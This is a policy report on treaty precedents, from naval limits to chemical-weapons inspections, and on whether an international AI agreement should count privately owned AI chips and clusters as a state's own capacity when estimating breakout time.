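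The Commission's draft convention of December 1930 covered soldiers, ships, aircraft and military spending. It did not limit factories, although it asked governments not to require military features in civil aircraft. When the conference opened in 1932, the French war minister, André Tardieu, unsuccessfully proposed international control of civil aviation. The League of Nations' *Progress Report to the General Commission* (1933) records that a committee could not agree on whether to abolish private arms manufacture and referred the question to a higher body. Germany walked out of the conference that October. In 1934 the United States sponsored a narrower treaty on making and selling arms (US State Department, *American sponsorship of a Treaty on the Manufacture of and Traffic in Arms*), but it never came into force.

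### Merchant ships and the Washington treaty

Warships were easier to limit by treaty because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy.

The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) covered private shipyards, whoever their customers were, because its limits on a ship's size applied to anything built "by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a member. If a yard took a warship order from a country outside the treaty, the yard's government had to promptly tell the other members the dates of the contract signing and the keel laying.

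Article XVII of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty barred a member at war from using warships that its yards were building for another country, or had built but not delivered. Britain had requisitioned two such ships in August 1914, both battleships that British companies had built for the Ottoman Empire. Article XXII let a member suspend most of its obligations during a war that affected its naval security, but not this ban, so the ban still applied when a government would most want to break it. It was never seriously tested, because the treaty expired before its members next fought a major naval war.

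Article XIV of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty banned preparing merchant ships in peacetime for the installation of "warlike armaments" that would convert them into warships. The only exception was stiffening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches in calibre. This exception added little military power, because armed merchant ships could not survive against real warships. Britain armed about 50 liners as makeshift cruisers in the Second World War, and they could patrol shipping routes, but two German battleships sank one of them, the *Rawalpindi*, in well under an hour.

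Japan's converted liners look like a much more serious failure of Article XIV. The blog Weapons and Warfare describes them as part of a "shadow" carrier programme meant to get round the treaty's tonnage limits. The two most capable were the *Kashiwara Maru* and the *Izumo Maru*, which the shipping company Nippon Yusen Kaisha ordered in late 1938. The navy paid 60% of the building cost in return for a design with a double hull, a strengthened main deck, extra height between decks, provision for aircraft lifts, and tanks for aviation fuel. The company wanted a top speed of 24 knots to save fuel, and the navy wanted at least 25.5. They compromised by installing the more powerful engines and limiting them to 80% of full power in peacetime.

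The navy took over both ships in February 1941, before their launch (History of War, *Junyo (or Hiyo) class aircraft carriers*). They entered service as the carriers *Jun'yō* and *Hiyō* in May and July 1942, about 15 and 18 months later. Even with this preparation, the navy budgeted ¥38 million for conversion on top of the ¥48 million purchase price. The ships were slower than purpose-built carriers and had little armour, but Japan badly needed replacements after losing four carriers at Midway in June 1942. That October, a torpedo from one of *Jun'yō*'s aircraft ended American efforts to save the damaged carrier *Hornet*.

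This was hedging through a private company, but it did not breach the Washington treaty. Japan had given notice in December 1934, the treaty expired on 31 December 1936, and the builders laid the first of the two keels in March 1939. The United States, France and Britain replaced the treaty in 1936 without Japan, according to the preamble in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

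Article XIV might not have stopped the two liners even if it had still applied. Japan could have argued that a fuel tank or a high ceiling was not a preparation for installing armaments, and the treaty gave no member the right to inspect another's shipyards.

It is less clear whether Article XIV restrained Japan while it was in force. The blog Weapons and Warfare names the three *Asama Maru*-class liners, which entered service around 1930, as the first subsidised ships in the programme. If they had carrier features, they would be a test of whether the article restrained Japan. But the blog is weak evidence, because it is unsigned and dates the navy's takeover of the later pair eight months too late.

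The navy's conversion of ships it already owned is better documented. Japan laid down the submarine tender *Takasaki* in 1935, while the treaty was in force. An American recognition guide by the Division of Naval Intelligence (1943) lists it as an aircraft carrier converted in 1940. Article XIV covered only merchant ships, so it did not prevent the navy from designing its own support ships for conversion.

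### Prohibitions on German industry

The Treaty of Versailles was much harsher towards Germany. It banned German military aircraft and submarines, and let arms factories operate only with Allied approval. The Allies also stopped German companies from building any aircraft, including civilian ones, until 1922.

After the First World War, the Allies allowed German civil aircraft under nine technical rules, which were supposed to keep an airliner too weak to serve as a bomber. A German aircraft could fly no faster than about 170 kilometres an hour and no higher than 4,000 metres, and could carry no more than 600 kilograms. Allied inspectors checked the factories.

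German companies responded to the prohibition by moving work abroad. Junkers opened a factory near Moscow, and Dornier built flying boats in Italy. German shipbuilders, including a Krupp yard, set up an office in The Hague in 1922 that designed submarines for foreign navies. The prohibition therefore reduced what Germany could build at home, but many of its designers kept working in their fields.

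The rules also came to obstruct French and British airlines that wanted to cross Germany, because from 1923 Germany controlled its own airspace and applied the same limits to foreign aircraft. On 22 May 1926 Germany signed an agreement in Paris with the Conference of Ambassadors, which represented France, Britain, Japan and Italy. The agreement removed the technical limits on civil aircraft and kept the ban on military ones. The League's archive lists the file on the agreement in its *Disarmament* inventory.

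German civil aviation then grew quickly. The airline Luft Hansa, founded in January 1926 with state support, gave pilots and navigators regular work. Its director, Erhard Milch, became the senior official in Hitler's new air ministry in 1933. Junkers built an armed version of the airline's Ju 52 as a temporary bomber for the new air force, whose existence Germany revealed in March 1935. The submarine designers were just as useful to rearmament. Germany commissioned its first new submarine in June 1935, 11 days after Britain accepted German naval rearmament in a treaty.

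The easing of 1926 probably mattered less than this sequence suggests. The German aircraft industry employed only a few thousand people in 1932, and the government had to spend enormous sums to enlarge it. Civil aviation gave Germany experienced designers, managers and crews, but most of the factories came later. The Allies had also stopped enforcing the remaining bans well before Germany openly broke them, and their inspectors left in early 1927.

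### Nuclear safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, relies on inspection. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The standard text, INFCIRC/153, covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere".

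This wording covers nuclear material regardless of who owns it, so a private company's uranium counts in the same way as a ministry's. It also covers material abroad that the state controls. The state must keep national accounts of nuclear material and report them to the IAEA, and it requires companies to supply the figures. Inspectors compare the records with what they find on site. They count and weigh items, take samples, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved anything between visits.

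West German and Japanese companies feared that inspection would expose trade secrets and put them at a disadvantage against American and British competitors, whose governments had nuclear weapons and did not have to accept it. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civil plants to inspection too. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to protect commercial secrets and avoid hampering a country's economic development.

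Finke suggests that states accepted this unprecedented degree of outside control because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. The concessions to industry must have helped too, since the countries with the largest civil programmes had the most to lose.

Enrichment and reprocessing remain lawful. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, a private company whose main shareholders are electricity companies, is building a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Construction began in 1993, and in August 2024 the company postponed completion for the 27th time, to the financial year ending in March 2027. It also runs an enrichment plant next door.

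At full capacity the Rokkasho plant would process 800 tonnes of fuel a year and separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A year's output would therefore be enough for about 1,000 bombs.

That scale makes accounting difficult. If inspectors could measure the flow of plutonium to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms a year, or ten bombs' worth. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that measurements at a much smaller plant, at Tokai, had fallen 206 kilograms short of estimates over about 25 years. It later attributed most of the gap to errors in the estimates and to plutonium left in waste. The IAEA therefore did not plan to rely on accounting alone at Rokkasho. It installed instruments during construction, set up an on-site laboratory with the Japanese authorities, and planned to keep inspectors there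 whenever the plant was running.

Japan could nationalize the Rokkasho reprocessing plant without breaching its safeguards agreement, and the IAEA would keep inspecting the same plutonium under the new owner. Japan would breach the agreement only if it diverted material or obstructed inspectors. However, inspectors can only raise an alarm, and cannot stop a government from sending soldiers to the plant.

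After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded fuel of its research reactors, hoping to have a bomb by April 1991. Inspectors were visiting only about every six months. The Gulf War stopped the work in January 1991. The reactors belonged to the state, but a government could divert a company's fuel in the same way.

Inspectors later learned that Iraq had a large secret programme alongside the declared one. In 1997 the IAEA responded with a model Additional Protocol, which gives it wider access and more information in states that accept it. The protocol does distinguish between public and private work. A state must declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls, even if no nuclear material is involved. For private research on enrichment or reprocessing that it does not fund or control,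 it need only "make every reasonable effort" to provide information. The drafters recognised that a government may not know what every company in its territory is studying.

Safeguards are weakest where the capability is knowledge. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Counting uranium at the plant could not have prevented that. A private company in Malaysia later made centrifuge parts for his network to supply to Libya. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw helping private groups acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

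Some states have gone beyond inspection and agreed not to have sensitive nuclear plants. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, and its own law forbids anyone to build a plant for either in the country. It has since opened a large nuclear power station that runs on imported fuel. The ban has lasted better than the rules on German aircraft, probably because the UAE chose it, owned no such plants to begin with, and received reactors and fuel in return.

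### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in force since 1997, had to cover far more companies because some chemicals used in weapons also have commercial uses. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas. Phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War, is now used to make plastics.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons completely, along with "any military preparations" to use them. It permits the same chemicals for peaceful purposes, but sorts the most important ones into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much civilian use they have.

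| Type of chemical | Example | When a state must declare a plant | Routine inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Nearly all production; a state may hold no more than a tonne in total | At short notice |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Usually above 1 tonne a year | Usually above 10 tonnes; 48 hours' notice |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes; 120 hours' notice |
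| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Above 200 tonnes a year; 30 tonnes for a plant making some riskier types | Above 200 tonnes; 120 hours' notice |

The last row covers plants that make nothing suspicious but could switch to making weapons. An ordinary pesticide factory, for example, may have reactors, pipes and safety equipment suitable for making nerve agents. Negotiators decided to monitor some of that capacity without limiting it.

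Only states can join the Chemical Weapons Convention, so Article VII makes each one responsible for its companies. A state must ban everyone on its territory from doing what the Convention bans states from doing, and must apply the criminal law enforcing that ban to its citizens abroad. It must also collect declarations from companies and ensure that inspectors can enter their sites. The US Constitution protects private premises from unreasonable searches, so Congress provided for warrants when an owner refuses entry.

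Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) as rigorous. That description fits visits to high-risk plants, which can last four days and include sampling, but visits are rare. States had declared roughly 5,000 industrial sites by 2019, and the OPCW made 241 industry inspections that year. At that rate, visiting every site once would take about 20 years, and an ordinary chemical factory may wait even longer because inspectors visit more dangerous plants more often.

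The Convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not. No state used this power in the Convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared a retaliatory request or the embarrassment of finding nothing. If states don't use the power, it does little to deter a government that wants to use an undeclared plant.

The chemical industry mostly supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies helped to design and test the inspections during the negotiations, and wanted to separate their business from poison gas. They also had a financial reason, because the Convention restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries outside it. American manufacturers warned the Senate that they could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not join.

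States have broken the Convention since then. Syria used sarin and chlorine after joining in 2013, and Britain and others concluded that Russia had used a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. These attacks came from state programmes. No member is known to have secretly converted an inspected private plant to make chemical weapons, but inspections do not fully explain this, because few governments have had reason to try. A state that wants a small quantity of nerve agent can make it in a government laboratory.

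A third inspection system covered a single private plant closely. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. For 13 years, it allowed up to 30 Soviet inspectors to live beside a factory in Magna, Utah, where the company Hercules had made rocket motors for one of the banned missiles, and check what left the factory. American inspectors did the same at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union. This was practical for one factory on each side, but few agreements could support it at thousands of sites.

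### A ban without inspectors

The text of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is as strict as that of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It bans making or keeping biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Each member must also prevent such work anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, including in private companies. But the convention has no routine inspections and no organisation like the OPCW to carry them out. Since 1987 members have been supposed to exchange annual reports about laboratories and vaccine plants, but many do not send them.

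The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network created in the 1970s that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. One of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could produce about 300 tonnes of anthrax in several months of wartime production. The plant was mainly meant to stand ready until it was ordered to start. Biopreparat shows how well an apparently civilian industry can hide a military reserve when inspections aren't allowed, although it belonged to the state and so is not a case of a government commandeering a company.

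Visits did help once they began. British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the programme was offensive, despite efforts to conceal the work. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets. American drug companies had opposed routine inspections. Russian experts had already visited Pfizer sites in 1994, under a separate arrangement, to look for evidence of an American weapons programme.

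The objection about cheating had some merit. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a few bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, and the same fermenter can make a vaccine one week and a weapon the next. Finding no violation at a biological plant would therefore be weaker evidence of compliance than finding none at a uranium plant. The commercial objection was also stronger than in the chemical industry, because a sample could reveal the strain or process on which a new drug's value may depend.

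### How the four answers performed

| Answer | Main cases | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore private capacity | The League's draft limits; in practice, the Biological Weapons Convention | Easy to agree, but no warning of conversion |
| Restrict preparation | Article XIV of the Washington treaty | Little proof that it worked; Japan prepared openly subsidised liners after it expired |
| Inspect | Nuclear safeguards; Chemical Weapons Convention; missile plants | Best record, especially where there was material to count |
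| Prohibit the activity | German aviation and arms industry; UAE enrichment and reprocessing | Failed in Germany once enforcement weakened; has held in the UAE |

Inspection has the best record, but the comparison makes it look more effective than it is. Most states that accept inspectors do not want the forbidden weapon, so their compliance partly reflects which states chose to join. Nuclear and chemical inspectors also had something physical to count. Where the forbidden capability was a design or a bacterial culture, inspection either missed it or never began.

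Governments find it much easier to bind an industry that would lose business by staying outside the agreement. Chemical manufacturers supported inspections that protected their export markets, and the UAE accepted a prohibition in return for reactors. German aircraft companies gained nothing by obeying the nine rules, so they went abroad. Drug companies saw mostly disadvantages in a biological protocol and helped to defeat it.

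Restricting preparation is a better policy than the case of Japan's liners suggests. Article XIV might have covered work such as strengthening decks and adding extra space, which was cheap during construction and expensive afterwards. Banning this work could have lengthened Japan's breakout time without stopping anyone from running a passenger line. To be effective, the ban needed clearer wording, inspectors in the shipyards, and rules for naval support ships as well as merchant ships.

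None of these agreements could stop a state from leaving. Japan had to give two years' notice to leave the Washington treaty, and its two liners did not become warships until more than five years after the treaty expired. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. The IAEA assumes that a state could turn separated plutonium into bomb components within weeks, so a country with a stock like Japan's could remain under full inspection throughout its notice period and still have a weapon soon afterwards.

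## Should an AI agreement count company capacity as the state's own?

Negotiators of an AI agreement have to decide whether to count company capacity, meaning companies' chips, models and staff, when they set a state's limits or estimate its breakout time. This matters because companies own most AI chips, and the chips would stay in a country that left the agreement, just as plutonium stays in a country that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

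The most workable approach is probably for an agreement to ban frontier training by anyone, and for treaty partners to count large private clusters in full when they estimate what a state could do after leaving. The ban would mean that it makes little difference who owns a data centre while the agreement is in force. The estimate should not discount clusters that the law makes hard to seize, because a state could exploit the discount.

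### The case for counting

A host state has police and legislative power over a company's data centre. If the law does not yet let ministers seize it, the legislature can change the law within days, as Britain's Parliament did for steel. Private ownership can delay a government, but treaty partners would be unwise to treat it as a lasting barrier.

An agreement that ignored companies would also be easy to evade. If it banned only state programmes, a renouncing state could close a government laboratory with 300 researchers, and all 300 could immediately join the national AI company, with their old ministry as its main customer. Because companies own most AI chips, such a ban would leave most of the world's capacity unrestricted even if every state complied. Banning frontier training by everyone would close this loophole without counting everyone's chips, but only while the state obeyed the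 ban.

Treaty partners also have to plan for the possibility that the state will break the agreement. They cannot count everything that might help it, as Lord Cecil objected in 1926, but the French test of how quickly a resource could be converted sets a reasonable limit. A cluster built for large training runs only needs to be given a new job, so large clusters should count, but a university's computer science department should not.

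The agreement might itself make seizure easier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for stopping work towards AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, register it, and bring it into a declared facility. Scher and colleagues point out that chips gathered this way are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. They would also be easier for the host government to take, since it would have an up-to-date list of what each company owned and where.

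Companies may add to a state's latent capability for their own reasons. Finke notes that if an agreement had a fixed end date and AI developers expected it to lapse, they could spend the final period preparing to expand. They might order chips and build data centres without training anything forbidden. The capacity available to their state would then grow each month without the state or the companies breaking a rule.

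Governments will count each other's companies as state capacity regardless of an agreement's terms. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts read the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the US National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will override a company's values once AI becomes strategically important. American analysts often regard Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalized. The article describes both readings as incomplete and this mutual suspicion as the biggest danger.

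A rule that formally counted companies as part of the state could confirm the suspicion that they are state assets. But a shared count would at least give both sides the same number of chips to argue about. Without one, each side would rely on its own intelligence estimates, which tend to allow for the worst.

### The case against counting

A government that tries to seize a company may fail or get much less than it expected. The Pentagon did not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic, and Power Jets lost its best engineers soon after the war. Counting a company's whole capacity as the state's would assume that the government could take it over efficiently, which most governments have not shown they can do.

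This objection is strongest for staff, who can resign, and weakest for chips. It also depends on the company resisting. If the company's directors agreed with the government about the crisis, they might sign a contract within a day, and the state would get the chips, the model and the researchers together.

Full counting could also leave a state with little to gain from renouncing frontier AI. A state with a 20,000-chip government laboratory and 200,000 chips in private hands would reduce its counted total by only 9% if it closed the laboratory and scrapped its chips. Its partners would still treat it as a near-frontier power. To change that, it would have to dismantle a civilian industry.

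The best reply is that an agreement can reward states for renouncing without changing what it counts. Non-nuclear states got inspected reactors and fuel under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield proposes a similar bargain for AI, in which only states with a certified system for regulating the companies on their territory could import the most advanced chips. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, only members could own large clusters without risking sanctions or even sabotage. A state would also benefit from its rivals' restraint, which is presumably why it would sign.

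Counting company capacity as the state's own would burden open economies most. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If the treaty counted everything that money bought as the US government's, the government would have to limit investments it had not made and in many cases knew little about. A country that attracted foreign cloud companies would use up its allowance on capacity that served those companies' customers. Some companies would respond by building in countries outside the agreement, where nobody would inspect them.

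The burden depends mostly on the cluster size at which counting starts. Belfield thinks governance of frontier AI can concentrate on the world's five to ten biggest companies, because nobody else can afford the largest training runs. That would spare nearly every business. But the draft by Scher and colleagues sets the threshold at 16 H100s, which cost only about $500,000 in 2025, so it would also cover many universities and medium-sized firms.

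The low threshold is meant to stop people from hiding a forbidden project in many small clusters. A much higher threshold would be enough for estimating breakout time, since a government in a hurry would go to the largest sites first. An agreement could therefore monitor small clusters but count only large ones as the state's own capacity.

Counting company capacity too strictly also carries risks. Finke argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, particularly if the main penalty is damage to its reputation. A government whose companies' chips already counted as its own would also have less to lose diplomatically by seizing them. Negotiators could reduce this second risk by treating a seizure as a serious event in its own right, even though the chips were already counted.

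### What international law already says

General international law does not normally treat a private company's acts as the state's. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in its Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001. In its commentary, the Commission accepts that the law could in theory attribute to a state everything its citizens and companies do. The law does not do this, partly to recognise that people acting on their own account are independent of their government.

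The rule has two exceptions that matter here. A state is responsible for what a company does on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The standard example of adoption is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice found that the militants' original attack was not an act of the Iranian state, but that the occupation became one once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities endorsed and decided to continue it.

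Courts have required a high degree of control before treating a group's acts as a state's own. In 1986 the same court held the United States responsible for financing, training and equipping the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. But it did not treat the contras' own abuses as American acts, because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which those abuses occurred. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, although it was deciding a different kind of question.

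These rules would attribute only some of a company's conduct to the state. If a ministry contracted a company to train a specific forbidden model, the company would be acting on the ministry's instructions, and the training would very probably be an act of the state. Conduct under informal control would be much harder to attribute. A government that held a minority stake, supplied most of a company's revenue and had helped to choose its chief executive might still not count as directing a particular training run.

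Nationalizing an AI company would not by itself make the company's actions the state's. International law treats even a state-owned company as separate, unless the company is exercising governmental authority or the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. A government that owned every share could therefore argue that the company had decided on its own to do a forbidden training run. Few people would believe this, but the other parties to the agreement would have to produce evidence that the state was responsible.

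More fundamentally, these rules all apply to conduct, and a company that merely owns 200,000 chips has done nothing that anyone could attribute to its government. The Articles on State Responsibility therefore do not settle whether a company's capacity counts as the state's, and negotiators would have to write their own rule.

In 1923, gunmen on Greek territory killed the Italian general Enrico Tellini, who was leading an international commission to mark the border with Albania. A panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and pursue the criminals. Even then, the state is responsible for its own negligence, and the killing is still a private act. States can accept wider duties than this general rule imposes.

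A treaty can make this idea a firm obligation, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by requiring its members to legislate for companies. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further by requiring each state to prohibit and prevent dangerous AI development within its borders and jurisdiction. Even a duty to prevent may not require a state to succeed. In 2007 the International Court of Justice read the duty to prevent genocide as a duty to use all means reasonably available. On that reading, a state that had used such means to stop a secret training run might not be in breach if it failed.

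States can also be slow to carry out such duties. In 2024, 27 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, 99% of members had set up the required national authority, but only 77% had full criminal penalties for chemical weapons offences and only 67% fully applied their law to offences by their citizens abroad (OPCW, 2024). Many of the states that lag behind probably have little chemical industry. But a gap in the law on conduct abroad would be serious for AI, because engineers in one country can start a training run in another.

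### Limits on activity and limits on capacity

An agreement can restrict what people do or what they have. The Washington treaty restricted what navies had, while the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restricts what industry does. A company may own a very large chemical plant if it uses toxic chemicals there only for peaceful purposes. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* traces this condition to Article VI.

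The draft by Scher and colleagues mainly limits activity. It forbids training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or giving an existing model more than 10²³ operations of further training. Training runs above 10²² operations need approval and supervision. A state must obey these limits and must not let any entity within its jurisdiction exceed them. Governments would not have to take ownership of chips, and large private data centres could stay where they are, running existing AI services under inspection.

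While states comply, holding ministries and companies to the same limit, with the same inspectors, largely removes the question of ownership. A government gains nothing by moving its programme into a company or by nationalizing one. Inspectors do not need to know whether a contract with the defence ministry amounts to control, because training that exceeds the limit would be forbidden either way. This is a major advantage over a ban on state programmes alone, which would require negotiators to decide when shareholdings or informal influence amount to state control.

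But the limits do little to reduce what a large cluster could do if enforcement stopped. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 200,000 H100s would need less than an hour and a half. A state could comply fully for ten years and still host companies able to exceed the limit on the day it left the agreement.

Its companies would still have to train a frontier model, with methods that might be years old if the agreement's restrictions on research had worked. But they would already have the input that takes longest to build.

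Scher and colleagues concede that keeping chips may make breakout time too short. They also say that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if everyone dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them. They decided against dismantling because it would deprive people of the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

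Their text nevertheless counts private capacity in two places. It lets the treaty's governing council cap the world's annual output of AI chips to keep states from stockpiling them for use after withdrawal. It also requires a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to remove or permanently disable every large cluster on its territory, including those belonging to companies.

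To carry out the second of these terms, a government would need the legal power to take chips from their owners and the means to find and move them. A government with that power could also send the chips to its own laboratory. So the more credible a state's promise to strip its companies of chips on leaving the agreement, the easier it would be for the state to use the chips itself. Counting those companies in full is reasonable, because the agreement itself would have given the government access to their chips.

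### Will governments nationalize AI companies?

Counting company capacity might matter only if governments are likely to nationalize AI companies, and forecasters disagree about how likely that is. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. They know of no credible account in which today's light regulation stays stable for long. One of their four scenarios is a "US National Project", in which the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They take the idea from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

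Barnett and Scher give no probability for this scenario. They favour an internationally coordinated halt and describe the national project largely to argue against it. Their work is therefore better evidence that people take a state takeover seriously than that one will happen.

The Cairo Review is more doubtful about formal nationalization but argues that a softer kind is already under way. It expects the American government first to demand information about models and clusters, then to require permission for some training and releases, and then to bring companies into classified work with guaranteed government access. A government would seriously consider taking ownership only if these measures failed or after a crisis. A direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, competition law and the constitution that nobody could resolve quickly.

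The US government has taken several steps in this direction. An executive order in 2026 invited developers to give the government access to new models before release, under a voluntary 30-day arrangement. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning. Adam Thierer recounts in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies, and that officials have reportedly discussed buying shares. Thierer opposes all of this because he thinks officials would end up choosing which companies and technologies succeed. But he lists supporters ranging from progressives to national security hawks, which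 suggests that the idea would survive a change of government.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that governments will assert control over the strategic uses of AI but leave the underlying technology in private hands. Defence contractors with security clearance would build the government's systems on top of commercial models. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts disagree about how likely a central government project is and takes no position, but argues that a government could get a similar result by claiming most of the chips.

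A government might also become an owner without planning to. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the leading developers as commercially fragile because they borrow far more than they earn. They expect that a failing developer would probably find a buyer, which could be the state, as it was for Uniper.

Most of these forecasts point to governments getting more access to what AI companies have, and differ mainly over who will own the companies. That disagreement matters less when deciding whether to count company capacity as the state's own, because a treaty partner worried about breakout cares about access. The partner would not be reassured that nationalization is unlikely if the government could still get a training run by contract or production order.

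Several of the events that could lead a state to nationalize its AI companies could also lead it to abandon an AI agreement. The Cairo Review lists four that could push Washington towards tighter control: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. This overlap should worry treaty partners, because nationalization that is unlikely in an ordinary year may be quite likely when a state is considering leaving the agreement.

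### Discounting for uncertain access

Negotiators could try to settle the argument by discounting company capacity, multiplying the number of private AI chips by the chance that the government could get hold of them in time. Suppose states A and B each host 200,000 of these chips. A has strong emergency powers and a 90% chance of gaining access within 90 days. B has strict constitutional protection for property, independent courts and a law that forbids ministers to commandeer AI companies, so its chance is 40%.

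| Method | State A | State B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full counting | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| No counting | 0 | 0 |
| Discount | 180,000 | 80,000 |

The discount seems to fit the facts best, because full counting would miss a real difference between the two states and no counting would leave out 400,000 chips. But a treaty that used the discount to set limits would reward B for a law it could repeal.

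Suppose the agreement allows each state 180,000 counted accelerators. A is already at the limit. B's companies can buy another 250,000, bringing their total to 450,000, because only 40% of them, or 180,000, count. If B's legislature then repeals the protective law and its chance of access rises to 90%, its count becomes 405,000, more than twice the limit. The repeal might take a day. B's partners could protest, but the extra chips would have been bought legally and would already be in B's data centres.

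The discount would have let B build up a reserve two and a quarter times the size of A's even if B's legislators had passed the law in good faith and their successors had repealed it in a panic.

A single percentage also leaves out how much the chance of access depends on the circumstances. B's government might have an 80% chance of access in a war scare, when few legislators would want to obstruct it, and a 20% chance in an ordinary dispute. If one crisis in three is a war scare, the average is 40%, or 80,000 chips. But B's partners most need to plan for the war scare, for which the right figure would be 160,000 chips.

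B also wouldn't usually end up with 80,000 chips. It would get nearly all 200,000 or hardly any, unless some companies cooperated and others held out. If each chip matched an H100 and ran at 40% of its capacity, training a model the size of Grok 4 would take 72 days on 200,000 chips and 181 days on 80,000. A partner that relied on the discounted figure of 80,000 would expect B to need six months to train such a model, but B might finish in less than three.

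Someone would also have to set the percentages. Inspectors can count chips, but estimating a state's chance of access means judging how courts, legislatures and company directors would act. American lawyers still disagree about whether the Defense Production Act would let the Pentagon override Anthropic's terms. China would be unlikely to accept a 90% rating for itself and 40% for the United States, given how its analysts interpret the Anthropic dispute.

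Legal protection still benefits treaty partners, because a government that has to repeal a law or fight a court case loses time and gives public warning. This benefit is better recorded as days of delay than as a lower chip count, so partners would count 200,000 accelerators for both states and add the expected legal delay to each one's breakout time.

A would need 89 days to produce a model the size of Grok 4, counting a week for the legal order, three days to secure the sites, a week of reorganisation with willing staff and 72 days of training. If B's protections extended the legal stage to 60 days, B would need 142 days. B's government might lose in court or in the legislature and never get the chips, but its partners could not safely rely on that. Under this method, B would get no extra chips for passing a protective law, and repealing it would shorten B's breakout time by at most 53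 days.

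## What terms could keep a state from using its companies as a reserve?

Treaty terms can slow a takeover by limiting what companies have or by putting some of it out of the government's reach. They can also give treaty partners earlier warning, but they cannot stop a determined government from sending police to a data centre.

### A register of large clusters

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a register of the chips in each large cluster. It would list their location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips.

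States could start tracking AI chips with existing methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a chip registry would take less than a year to set up. Operators would report their chips, inspectors would count a random sample, and cameras would show whether anyone removed chips between visits. A breach would show up as missing or surplus chips in a count. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because several sites can share one training run and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

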